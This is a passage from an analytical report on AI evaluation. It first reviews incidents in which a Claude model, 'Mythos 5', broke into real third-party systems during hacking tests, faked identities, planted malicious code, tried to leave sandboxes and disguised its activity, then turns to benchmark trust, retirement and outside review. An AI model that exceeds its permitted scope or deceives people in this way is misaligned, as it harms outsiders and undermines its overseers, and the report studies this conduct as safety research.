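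Opus 4.7 had a different fault. It identified its target as a real company but treated the company as having agreed to take part. More evidence that the company was real made no difference. A notice forbidding access reduced the share of replays in which the model touched the company's system from 69% to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero.

All these replays start from transcripts in which a model was already well into a run, so they can exaggerate how often it would misbehave in a run started from the beginning. Anthropic also used AI graders to classify most of the results. The company is more confident in comparisons between conditions than in the individual rates, and its case against Mythos 5 depends mainly on those comparisons.

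### Why Anthropic's audit missed the problem

Anthropic admits that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. One reason it gives is that it had never run a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted scope. In the replays, Mythos 5 mostly stopped when the facts were unmistakable, so a test that made the danger obvious could have produced a false pass. A test with a permitted solution could also have produced one, because a model that solves the task within scope has less reason to go outside it.

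Anthropic had also compared two candidate versions of Mythos 5. One was trained partly on early versions of tasks that couldn't be completed properly and rewarded the model for accepting failure. The other was trained without these tasks and was penalized for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. Anthropic released the second version, which did slightly worse in the alignment evaluations, though the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees had found it much more usable, and weak evidence suggested that the impossible tasks made models lazy.

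A difference within normal variation may still be real. Suppose one version misbehaves in 2% of test runs and the other in 4%. With 200 runs of each, the standard error of the difference is about 1.7 percentage points, so a doubling of the rate could easily be mistaken for chance. Anthropic couldn't determine from its evaluations whether the second version was more dangerous, but its employees could easily tell that it was more pleasant to use.

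Anthropic now says that leaving out the special tasks was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's misalignment. As evidence, it compared Mythos 5 with a version trained on more of these tasks, using 12 scenarios designed to provoke biased reasoning. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, the version with more training on these tasks averaged about 2.8 and Mythos 5 about 4.1. The company wrote the scenarios after it knew what to look for, so it could not have used this result when it chose between the candidates.

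It did not find a single cause for the biased reasoning. Models may learn to expect simulations because so many of their training tasks are simulated. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that a website or program was fake, which was true in training. Many of these tasks were also faulty and had no proper solution, much like the tests in which the incidents occurred.

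### The test Anthropic built afterwards

Anthropic has since added three simulated scenarios to its pre-release testing. The first is a misconfigured capture-the-flag task with no solution within its scope, in which an AI auditor simulates the surrounding world and tries to elicit bad behaviour. The second tests whether models doing ordinary software work try to escape a sandbox, or restricted environment. The third is a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack.

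| Model | Severe harm in the capture-the-flag task | Attempted to leave the sandbox | Attacked the simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

Severe harm includes faking an identity, planting malicious code, deceiving a person and breaking into a third party's system. The capture-the-flag figures come from 150 runs, enough to show that Mythos 5 was much worse than the rest but not to tell Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 apart. The two newest models are an improvement on Mythos 5, as Anthropic says, but both had higher rates of severe harm than Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so the figures don't show steady progress from one generation to the next.

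The other two columns show how much the choice of scenario matters. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 performed worst in all the replications, but Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave the sandbox more often than Mythos 5 did. In the Hugging Face scenario, every released model had a perfect record, so a suite that relied on it alone would have passed Mythos 5, which had attacked real systems in two separate sets of tests. The scenario can still detect some dangerous models, since a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to cheat carried out the attack in 38% of runs.

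Anthropic gives several reasons to be careful with the capture-the-flag rates. The auditor tries to provoke misconduct, which probably makes the rates higher than in a fixed test. Nobody knows how often real users give a model an impossible task with unclear limits. The results also depend on how the auditor works, so Anthropic does not trust them to rank its models precisely.

The test's most serious limitation is that the models correctly believed they were in a simulation. In 76% of the runs where Mythos 5 did severe harm, it treated the whole environment as fake. In the other 24%, it accepted that the systems were real but took the people for bots or actors. It never did severe harm after stating that both the systems and the people were real. The test therefore measures what models do when they believe that nobody can get hurt. The results are still useful because Mythos 5 also wrongly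 called the real internet a simulation.

Outsiders had less chance than usual to check the improvement before release. In September, eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that Anthropic had not given AISI early access to Mythos 5.1.

### Two analyses of the AISI incident

AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of the AISI incident on October 23. AISI (2026) examined why Mythos 5 had attacked the open-source project. Its researchers gave the model a summary of its actions so far and either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the researchers repeatedly edited the summary to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the attack rate did not fall. When asked about harm, the model often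 agreed that the attack would cause some, so its answers were a poor guide to what it would do.

AISI also found that Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that real targets were simulated, but never wrongly argued that a target was real. If the model were simply confused, it should have made some mistakes of both kinds, so this pattern supports the charge of biased reasoning.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of AISI's 43 runs with Mythos 5. Anthropic replayed the main transcript from one point with several models. According to Kumari, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, and three other models did so in 0% to 13%. The instructions and environment were much the same for all four, so the difference must come largely from the models.

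The two analyses therefore agree on the main point, that the model's own reasoning and conduct contributed to the incident. They also weaken a reassuring result from September, when a plain statement that a system was real stopped Mythos 5 from continuing its original attack. In AISI's replays, a plain statement that the target was a real person did not stop the model. The statement's position may explain part of the difference. AISI put it in a summary of earlier events, while Anthropic put it in the latest response the model received, and Anthropic's experiment with reminders showed that recent text has much more effect.

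Accounts differ on why newer Claude models attacked less often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes two explanations, better training and awareness of being tested. In September, Anthropic had credited changes in its training. AISI found that the newer models more often said they were being tested.

A model that thinks its surroundings are fake may treat harmful actions as acceptable, as Mythos 5 apparently did, which can make test results look worse than behavior in real use. If a model instead thinks someone is judging its conduct, it has a reason to behave well, and the results can look better than real use. A count of how often models mention a simulation therefore does not show which way a score is wrong. Evaluators could learn more by comparing attack rates in runs where a model voices each suspicion with those in runs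 where it does not, although a model may have a suspicion that it does not write down.

AISI reported similar behaviour and similar faulty justifications in models other than Anthropic's, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in a range of simulated scenarios. It studied only hacking tests, so it could not say whether the same reasoning appears in other kinds of work.

METR may provide a more independent account. In September, Anthropic gave METR access to transcripts and employees to investigate the company's four cases over an initial eight weeks, with the option of an extension. AISI also planned to have METR review its own incident. METR does not appear to have published either investigation by early December 2026, so the only detailed explanations of these cases come from the organizations that ran the tests or built the model.

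### A faulty test, a misaligned model or missed warnings

There is a strong case that the test environments explain how the models reached real people. Anthropic still believes that its incidents would not have happened in sealed environments. In some of AISI's runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could not solve the task within its limits. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or acting against outsiders online. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the incidents had different causes but shared one failure, that nobody was monitoring the tests as they ran. In the same article, *AI agents went rogue again*, Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of the evaluation organization Apollo Research, defended AISI's experiment as reasonable practice but agreed that it should have had purpose-built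 monitoring.

A faulty environment does not explain why models behaved so differently in the same conditions. AISI also saw unsanctioned actions in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly. This evidence and the replays make it very likely that Mythos 5 had an alignment problem. The problem was fairly narrow, since Anthropic found no sign in its own four cases that a model was pursuing a goal beyond the assigned task or hiding what it had done. In the AISI incident, however, Mythos 5 did disguise its earlier activity.

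It is less clear how far the problem reaches. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to carry out an attack. Its sandbox test gives some reason to doubt this, because Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs that involved ordinary programming and data work. Biased reasoning also can't fully explain why Mythos 5 did severe harm far more often than Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 in the capture-the-flag test, since it scored somewhat better than both on Anthropic's scale for that fault. Recklessness, or a greater ability to carry out a plan, may have mattered more.

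Several people had seen parts of the problem before July. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6 and disagreed mainly about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment. METR thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results. Neither organization knew that an early version of the same model had broken into a third party's systems in January. Anthropic's system cards had also described milder cases, including one in which Claude Fable 5 reasoned its way into price-fixing during a business simulation.

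In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults such as broken tasks and opportunities to cheat. It later found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its automated monitors' warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer. AISI admits that it did not reconsider open internet access quickly enough as models became more capable.

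These warnings look clearer in hindsight than they were. None of them predicted that a model would attack outsiders during a test, and METR's criticism concerned a different model. But METR had questioned whether the assessment could detect misalignment, and Anthropic needed to know that when the second candidate for Mythos 5 scored slightly worse. If a test may miss misalignment, knowing that a small drop is within its normal variation offers little reassurance. Anthropic could have run more tests or designed harder ones before it chose the version its employees preferred.

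## Surveys and usage records: do people abandon a discredited metric?

People can distrust a metric and still use it, so their opinions of a discredited benchmark are poor evidence of whether they still use it. Release announcements and public leaderboards are better evidence, because they record which benchmarks developers and evaluators still report. Less is known about the businesses that buy AI systems.

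### Eight researchers and their leaderboards

Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), in *The Trust Paradox*, interviewed eight computer scientists about how they choose language models. Three worked on natural language processing, two on human-computer interaction, two on systems and privacy, and one in another area. Seven knew that developers can tune a model to a fixed benchmark, and one brought up the Llama 4 episode. Sadeghi and colleagues report that all eight were sceptical of rankings but kept using them as a rough guide. One described a ranking as "like a prior to somehow limit my search space".

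The study's counts weaken the claim that people kept using leaderboards they distrusted. Five of the eight participants had known little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand, and only three described using one to narrow their choice. One researcher said "I've never checked it," and so can hardly be counted as a continuing user.

Seven of the eight chose models mainly on colleagues' recommendations, seven tried models out themselves, and five considered cost, which most leaderboards leave out. A poor ranking can still be useful to someone who tests models anyway. If a researcher has time to test only three of 20 models, three picked at random will include the best one for the job 15% of the time. If a leaderboard's top three include it half the time, the researcher does much better by testing those, even though the leaderboard is often wrong. Using a ranking this way requires little trust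 in it, so the behaviour is less paradoxical than the study's title suggests.

The three language researchers had another reason to use rankings. They said reviewers expect their papers to include comparisons with the highest-ranked models, so a researcher who has lost faith in a benchmark may still need to report results on it to get published. The researchers in human-computer interaction and in systems and privacy did not feel this pressure.

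All eight participants preferred leaderboards based on users' votes over those based on fixed benchmarks, although five raised the possibility of manipulated votes. Votes seemed to them easier to understand and closer to real use. One participant could not tell what a score of 68% or 72% on MMLU, the general-knowledge exam, would mean. But the interviewers showed everyone examples of both kinds of leaderboard, so some participants probably formed this preference during the interview. The preference is therefore weak evidence about whether the dispute over Chatbot Arena changed anyone's habits.

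Interviews with eight people can show that a way of thinking exists and explain the reasons for it, but they can't show how common it is. Even in a random sample, seven out of eight would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 47% to nearly 100%. This sample was not random, because the researchers recruited the six graduate students and two postdoctoral researchers through one university's computer science department and through personal contacts. They interviewed each person only once, so they could not observe whether anyone stopped using a leaderboard after a scandal.

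### What developers highlighted in 2025

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) records every benchmark mentioned in the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. It found 231 benchmarks in 112 of the announcements, while the other 27 mentioned none.

Few of these benchmarks were widely used. Most (146, or 63.2%) were mentioned by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. The most popular, the mathematics competition AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of releases. SWE-bench Verified came seventh in a ranking by √(number of developers × number of releases), a formula that limits the influence of developers with many releases. Most of the benchmarks (71.9%) were published in the previous three years. Because so many appear only once or twice, a benchmark's absence from a developer's next announcement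 doesn't suggest a loss of confidence in it.

Baack and colleagues conclude that criticism of a benchmark's quality seems to have little effect on its popularity. Their main example is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. More than 60% of its mentions came after FutureHouse published its critique of the chemistry and biology answers in July 2025. That is more than a steady rate of mentions would produce, so the critique clearly did not stop developers from adopting the exam. But the exam was new that year, and new benchmarks take time to spread, so the critique may still have slowed adoption. Comparing the exam with an uncriticized benchmark of the same age would help show whether it did.

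Developers could also have judged the problem to be small. Chemistry, biology and medicine make up about 18% of the exam. If 29% of the answers in those subjects are wrong, the errors affect about 5% of all questions (0.18 × 0.29 ≈ 0.05). FutureHouse did not check the mathematics questions, which make up 41%, so this estimate covers only the known errors.

MMLU shows how hard it is to tell why developers drop a benchmark. Researchers had found many errors in it, including wrong official answers. In 2025 it was still the most popular benchmark for fully open-source models and the sixth most popular for open-weight ones, but it ranked only 35th for closed models. All developers had the same reason to worry about the errors, so the errors alone don't explain the gap. Saturation is a more likely cause, because the strongest models had little room left to improve on MMLU.

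Baack and colleagues had data from only one year, so they could not test whether criticism predicts a benchmark's disappearance. That would require following criticized and uncriticized benchmarks of similar age and difficulty for several years. The study also leaves out system cards and technical reports, where a developer may keep publishing a score that it no longer advertises. Developers can also switch to their own benchmarks. The researchers found 36 that a developer had wholly or partly created and then used to promote its own models.

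### Who kept reporting SWE-bench scores

OpenAI's two withdrawals in 2026 allow a more direct test. On February 23, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and asked other developers to do the same. On July 8, it also withdrew support for the replacement, SWE-Bench Pro.

OpenAI followed its own advice after the first withdrawal, but Anthropic did not. R&D World (2026) compiled the figures in the table in June from the two companies' documents.

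| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Not reported | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 69.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | 77.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 80.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | 80.3% |

Anthropic also reported that its Verified score rose from 80.8% to 87.6% with Claude Opus 4.7, according to AllThings.How. Anthropic had already included Pro in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, before OpenAI's recommendation, so its Pro scores are not evidence that OpenAI persuaded it to switch.

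Both companies' choices matched their commercial interests. Anthropic's best model led GPT-5.5 by almost 22 points on Pro, so OpenAI had more to gain from a change of benchmark. Each may also have believed it was reporting the most useful scores, and the published results aren't enough to distinguish the two motives.

There is less evidence about Google. Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog, reproduces a comparison from Anthropic's June system card that gives Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 80.6% on Verified, a figure from Google's own published card. Google had therefore reported Verified for that model, and Anthropic still found the comparison useful in June, but this doesn't show that Google kept reporting Verified after OpenAI's request.

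Anthropic's advertising did change after the second withdrawal. The text of *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, published on July 24, cites Frontier-Bench and CursorBench for coding and does not mention SWE-bench. In September, the opening summary of *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) described completed work instead, including the migration of 680,000 lines of code in less than a day.

OpenAI's audit may have contributed to this change, but saturation would also explain it. A model that scores 95% on Verified can gain at most five more points, whereas Opus 5 more than doubled its predecessor's score on Frontier-Bench, a gain that is easier to promote. Launch posts are selective, and a benchmark missing from the text can still appear in a chart or a system card.

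Organizations that compare models from several developers also reacted differently. The Decoder reported that Artificial Analysis, which objected to the copying of solutions, had dropped Pro about three weeks before OpenAI's retraction. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) had earlier moved its dashboard from Verified to Pro. It explained that models were approaching the ceiling of older benchmarks and that developers were switching, but did not mention faulty tests.

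People still used Verified. The leaderboard vals.ai listed Fable 5 at 95% in June, and a guide for business customers by Tech Jacks Solutions described this as a figure that "enterprise teams can cite". The company valued the score because vals.ai does not belong to Anthropic. An independent run can show that a developer exaggerated its results, but it uses the same faulty tests and can't correct for answers the model has memorized.

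In November, Ganhotra (2026) wrote in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that AI companies still used coding scores to promote models and that businesses still used them to choose which tools to buy. The essay gives an expert's opinion and does not count purchases. Records of actual use would be better evidence. For Epic's sepsis model, such records show that many health care organizations kept the first version for years after the critical study.

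OpenAI and Artificial Analysis most clearly dropped a SWE-bench benchmark because of its faults. OpenAI had audited the tasks itself, and Artificial Analysis acted on evidence of copying in actual runs. Developers and evaluators who could only read about the faults were slower to stop using the benchmark, or stopped for other reasons. These are only a few organizations, but the pattern is plausible because direct evidence is harder to dismiss than a competitor's report.

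### Why known weaknesses persist

Two large reviews show that weaknesses in benchmarks are widespread and that researchers have described them for years. Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 conference articles from 2018 to 2024 and used keywords, a language model and expert readers to select 445 that introduced benchmarks. Besides the shortage of validity evidence and statistical tests, they found that fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks and only 35.2% of the articles compared their results with those of similar benchmarks. These counts are approximate because two readers who coded the same articles agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

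Eriksson and colleagues instead reviewed about 110 works from 2014 to 2024 that mainly criticized benchmarks. They found these works by following citations, starting with a 2021 paper on general-purpose benchmarks. They grouped the problems into nine kinds, including poor documentation, weak construct validity, commercial pressure and the gaming of results. Almost 55% of the works came from 2023 or later. Because they deliberately selected critical works, their review can't show how common each problem is among benchmarks.

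The two reviews and the interviews suggest several reasons why the problems last.

Vague definitions protect a benchmark from criticism. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 78.2% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. For example, if a critic shows that a model with a high "harmlessness" score gives dangerous advice, the benchmark's makers can reply that they meant something narrower. They would find it much harder to defend a wrong answer to an arithmetic problem.

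About four in ten of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed reused material from earlier benchmarks, so an error can outlast the benchmark where it first appeared.

Researchers also get little reward for careful evaluation. Eriksson and colleagues cite research showing that work on datasets has low status in machine learning, while new models and record scores bring publications, customers and investors. Developers who look hard for faults in their own results risk lowering a score they want to advertise. In one study they cite, only nine of 30 models came with any report on the overlap between training data and test questions.

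Finally, the first developer to leave a shared benchmark is at a disadvantage. Suppose ten developers all report results on the same flawed test. If one stops, it loses its comparison with the other nine, while each of them loses only one. All ten might prefer a better test, but each has a reason to wait for the others. A widely accepted replacement would make leaving easier. OpenAI proposed a replacement in February but did not name one in July.

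### How trust responds to a correction

A benchmark's makers may also worry that admitting an error will drive users away, but no published experiment appears to have tested this for AI benchmarks. The closest work that Sadeghi and colleagues discuss is a study of social media by Eslami and co-authors. Most of its participants had not known that an algorithm chose the posts they saw, and they reconsidered their trust when they found out. That result applies only partly to benchmarks, because the participants learned about a hidden process, not an admitted and corrected mistake. They may also have kept using the service after reconsidering their trust.

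In theory, a correction should lower trust in a benchmark's old scores, but by showing that its makers publish bad news, it should also make it more reassuring when they report no faults at other times. Suppose half of all benchmarks have a serious fault, and that candid makers find and publish 80% of the faults in their benchmarks while secretive makers publish 10%. If no fault has been reported, the chance that a benchmark has a serious one is about 17% (0.10/0.60) with a candid maker and about 47% (0.45/0.95) with a secretive one. Other things being equal, users should therefore prefer a benchmark whose makers have a record of admitting errors.

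This reasoning assumes that users believe the makers are candid. When OpenAI withdrew its support for Pro, some people saw the audit as an excuse. *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal Sina, reports complaints that OpenAI had changed the exam paper because it couldn't bear to lose, just after xAI's Grok 4.5 had overtaken it. If users attribute every correction to self-interest, companies gain no trust by admitting errors and have less reason to look for them.

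An experiment could measure these effects by showing people the same ranking with no correction, a correction from the benchmark's makers, or a correction from a competitor. It should record which model each person then chooses and how much they say they trust the ranking. Sadeghi and colleagues also call for studies of how leaderboards affect people's actual choices.

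## Repair, retirement and outside review: what developers and evaluators do next

After a public failure, a benchmark's makers can correct its tasks, keep new ones secret or build a replacement, and users can stop reporting the old score. Outsiders can also review the test or the conclusions a company draws from it. These responses address different faults, so one that fixes bad grading may not help a benchmark whose tasks have leaked.

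| Response | Fault it addresses | Main cost | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the tasks | Wrong answers and unfair grading | Expert labour; old and new scores no longer match | GPT-4o's score doubled after the 2024 screening of SWE-bench, but at least 82 faulty tasks got through |
| Keep a held-out set | Training on the questions | Outsiders can't check the questions | No sign that it delays saturation, though only four of 60 benchmarks had one |
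| Write new tasks privately | Answers already on the internet | Experts' time | New questions exposed contaminated models that paraphrases had missed |
| Replace the benchmark | Saturation and accumulated faults | A break in the record | OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-Bench Pro in under five months |
| Retire the benchmark | Continued use of a misleading score | Lost comparisons | Anthropic kept reporting SWE-bench Verified after OpenAI stopped |
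| Commission outside review | The developer's self-interest | Access, time and confidentiality | METR found that an Anthropic report understated how fast its research was accelerating |

### Corrections, secret questions and replacements

Corrections help most when the grading is wrong. They don't help with contamination, because a model that has memorized a bug fix can still reproduce it after someone rewrites the task description. Corrections also make scores harder to compare. Claude Opus 4.5's scores of 42% and 95% on CORE-Bench carry the same benchmark name, although the grader changed in between. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) recommends printing a version number beside the benchmark's name wherever a score appears, which would take almost no effort.

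A held-out test set protects against training on its questions only until someone uses it. Evaluators usually reach a commercial model through its developer's servers, so the developer receives every question. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, warn that a company's next model may have been trained on questions that evaluators gave its previous one. Using each secret question only once is the safest approach, but it requires a constant supply of new questions.

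Secrecy also fails if the material behind a question is public. If a hidden task is built from a published bug fix, the answer may be in a model's training data even if the task never leaked. Privately written tasks avoid this, but users then have to trust the writers. Experts can write questions with wrong answers, as the dispute over Humanity's Last Exam showed. Fewer people can find these errors when the questions are secret.

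A replacement benchmark can introduce its own bias. Wohnig and colleagues criticize Humanity's Last Exam for keeping only questions that a chosen group of models failed. Suppose two models each answer half of all questions correctly, and their errors are unrelated. On a test of only the questions the first model failed, the first scores zero and the second 50%, although neither is better. The test therefore puts the chosen models at a disadvantage against any model outside the group.

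Better test design would make some of these repairs unnecessary. For example, Anthropic advised in November 2026 that safety tests count needless refusals as well as harmful answers. A model that refuses everything would fail such a test. But if the developer runs the test itself, buyers still have to trust the developer to report the result accurately.

### Deciding when to retire a benchmark

San Joaquin and colleagues set out a three-stage procedure for retiring benchmarks, which they call deprecation. Someone assesses the benchmark against a list of criteria, publishes a report explaining the decision, and then notifies its users.

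Developers can retire part of a benchmark and keep the rest. One study found errors in 57% of the virology questions it checked in MMLU, the general-knowledge exam, but in only 6.49% of MMLU questions overall. On those figures, MMLU's developers could withdraw the virology questions and keep most of the others. San Joaquin and colleagues suggest partial retirement for correctable problems, such as leaked questions or a few wrong answers. They recommend full retirement when the task no longer matters or the benchmark rests on an outdated assumption.

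Benchmark makers know their tests best, but they may have run out of money or lost interest, or they may want to protect their reputation. The framework therefore lets a government agency, industry group or public-interest organization retire a benchmark without the makers' agreement. The makers can appeal. The appeals process needs at least a named contact, a deadline and the option to propose partial retirement, and it should involve a board of independent experts.

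SWE-bench Verified is a good test of the procedure because so much is known about its faults. The table applies the paper's seven criteria to it.

| Criterion | Meaning | Does it apply to SWE-bench Verified? |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Scores are close to the maximum | Yes: the top score was 95.5% by June 2026 |
| Contamination | Models have memorized test material | Yes, but the effect on scores is disputed |
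| Statistical bias | Unbalanced questions reward a shortcut, such as always giving the commonest answer | No clear evidence |
| High annotation error rate | Many answers or labels are wrong | Yes: OpenAI found serious faults in at least 16.4% of tasks |
| Task obsolescence | The task no longer matters | No: people still need bugs fixed |
| Invalidated assumptions | A simplification no longer fits real use | Partly: agents now do much longer jobs than most of these fixes |
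| Semantic drift | The meaning of the task or its labels has changed | No |

Developers next decide whether to retire only some of the tasks or the whole benchmark. Removing the 82 faulty tasks would leave 418. Removing contaminated tasks as well would leave far fewer, because Wu and colleagues judged only 174 of the original 500 uncontaminated for the leading entries of October 2025. If those are faulty at the same 16.4% rate, about 145 usable tasks remain. A model that scored 90% on them would have a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, too large to distinguish leading models half a point apart. Removing faulty tasks also worsens saturation, since it raises every model's score.

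The case for full retirement is therefore strong when the purpose is to compare the best models. But a developer of small models that score around 40% could still learn something from the 418 tasks. San Joaquin and colleagues allow for this by recommending separate lists of retired benchmarks for different uses.

The report on Verified would then name the affected version, give the evidence, set a date and recommend an alternative if one exists. It would also explain how to read old results. A sensible rule would be to ignore gaps of a few points but still accept that a model scoring 80% was better than one scoring 40%. OpenAI's announcement in February 2026 did part of this, but it recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the alternative.

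In the last stage, the benchmark's website and leaderboard would carry a notice like the ones journals attach to retracted papers. OpenAI could ask its competitors to stop using Verified, but could not make them. San Joaquin and colleagues want regulators to discourage the use of retired benchmarks. In their plan for the European Union, the AI Office would keep a list of retired safety tests, and companies selling models there would have to update their documentation by a deadline.

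A regulator can also recommend the wrong test. To illustrate the procedure, the paper includes a fictional notice, dated May 2025, in which a government body partly retires the original SWE-bench and tells users to switch to SWE-bench Verified. If a regulator had issued it, the change would have taken effect in November 2025, three months before OpenAI abandoned Verified. An appeals process would not have helped, because it only lets makers defend benchmarks that the regulator rejects, so nobody could have challenged the recommendation of Verified. The paper also sets no thresholds for its criteria, so two agencies could reach opposite decisions about the same benchmark.

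### FrontierMath: a secret test with an interested sponsor

In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. It wrote the problems with professional mathematicians and kept nearly all of them private. According to TIME, the models then available scored 2%, and a month later OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored 25.2%.

On the day of the o3 announcement, Epoch AI updated its paper to acknowledge OpenAI's support. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote them had not known this. In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, wrote on LessWrong that the contract had prevented the group from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. Besiroglu said Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for permission to tell contributors. Besiroglu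 added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch AI was keeping a held-out set to check models' results independently.

The problems were kept secret to protect the test, but OpenAI, one of the companies being compared, could read them. Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the agreement. Even without training on the problems, though, a company that can read them can learn which kinds of mathematics to practise and which version of its model does best. If the access had been disclosed earlier, readers could have allowed for this advantage when they saw the 25.2% score, although OpenAI would still have had it.

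A held-out set is a reasonable remedy, but a small one can detect only large differences. Epoch AI planned a set of about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. If a model solved a quarter of those and a quarter of the other 250, the difference between the two scores would have a standard error of about 6.7 percentage points. An unfair advantage would therefore have to reach about 13 points to be clearly distinguishable from chance.

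In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the publicly released o3 model and reported a score of about 10%, 15 points below the score OpenAI had advertised. The gap is about four times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power, a better internal scaffold or a different set of problems, since the benchmark had grown from 180 problems to 290. OpenAI had also tested an earlier version of o3 in December 2024, so both scores could be correct. As with Llama 4, a buyer who expected the released model to match the advertised score would have been disappointed.

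FrontierMath kept its credibility with some users after the dispute, though they seem to have trusted OpenAI's own score less. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) used the benchmark in an update to the International AI Safety Report, which 30 countries back. They wrote that the leading score had risen from about 10% at the start of 2025 to about 25%. If they had started from OpenAI's 25.2%, the benchmark would have shown no progress that year.

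### METR's plan for investigating incidents

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, and a better benchmark would not have explained why. A week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, METR proposed a procedure for investigating such cases, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Companies would keep systematic records of incidents in which agents act against their developers' or users' intentions. Independent researchers would then investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation in depth. METR had already documented 44 incidents, including some in which agents faked results or tried to hide what they had done.

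Investigators would first establish which models took part, what safeguards were on, how the agents' reasoning changed, and whether the agents deceived anyone or worked together. They would also examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause, such as a training run that rewarded similar behaviour, and judge whether the company's planned remedy would fix it.

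Investigators need to run the models themselves, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. METR's most demanding suggestion is an ablation, in which researchers remove part of the training data and observe whether the behaviour changes. An ablation can distinguish between causes that transcripts alone can't, but it requires training another model.

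METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests publishing a narrower one first. Its own six-day inquiry at OpenAI fell well short of a full investigation. A company that funds a full investigation would be paying for evidence that might embarrass it, which is a good reason not to let the company choose which incidents to investigate.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

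METR reviews Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that the danger from its models is low. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave the reviewers drafts with and without redactions, so they could see what the public version would leave out.

The reviews have become more critical about one risk, that AI will speed up AI research so much that dangerous abilities appear suddenly. METR (2026) judged in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about this risk. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR objected to the survey's sample size and wording, and noted that earlier research had found it hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

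Anthropic's next report, in August, still rated the risk low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, found that the company was less confident than before because its best task-based tests had saturated. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its speed.

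On November 5 METR published two further reports. In one, it reviewed the August report, including a private version and other unpublished data, and said that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In the other, METR gave its own estimate after 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main result, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

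METR's figure of two does not by itself contradict Anthropic's August statement, because METR compared the present with the past, while Anthropic compared its research with the same research done without AI. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without that extra help would be about 1.2 times the old one, so AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (2/1.2). The full effect would be somewhat larger, since Anthropic's researchers already had some help from AI in the earlier period. METR's criticism of the August report therefore depends on the unpublished data, and outsiders can't use the headline figure to check it.

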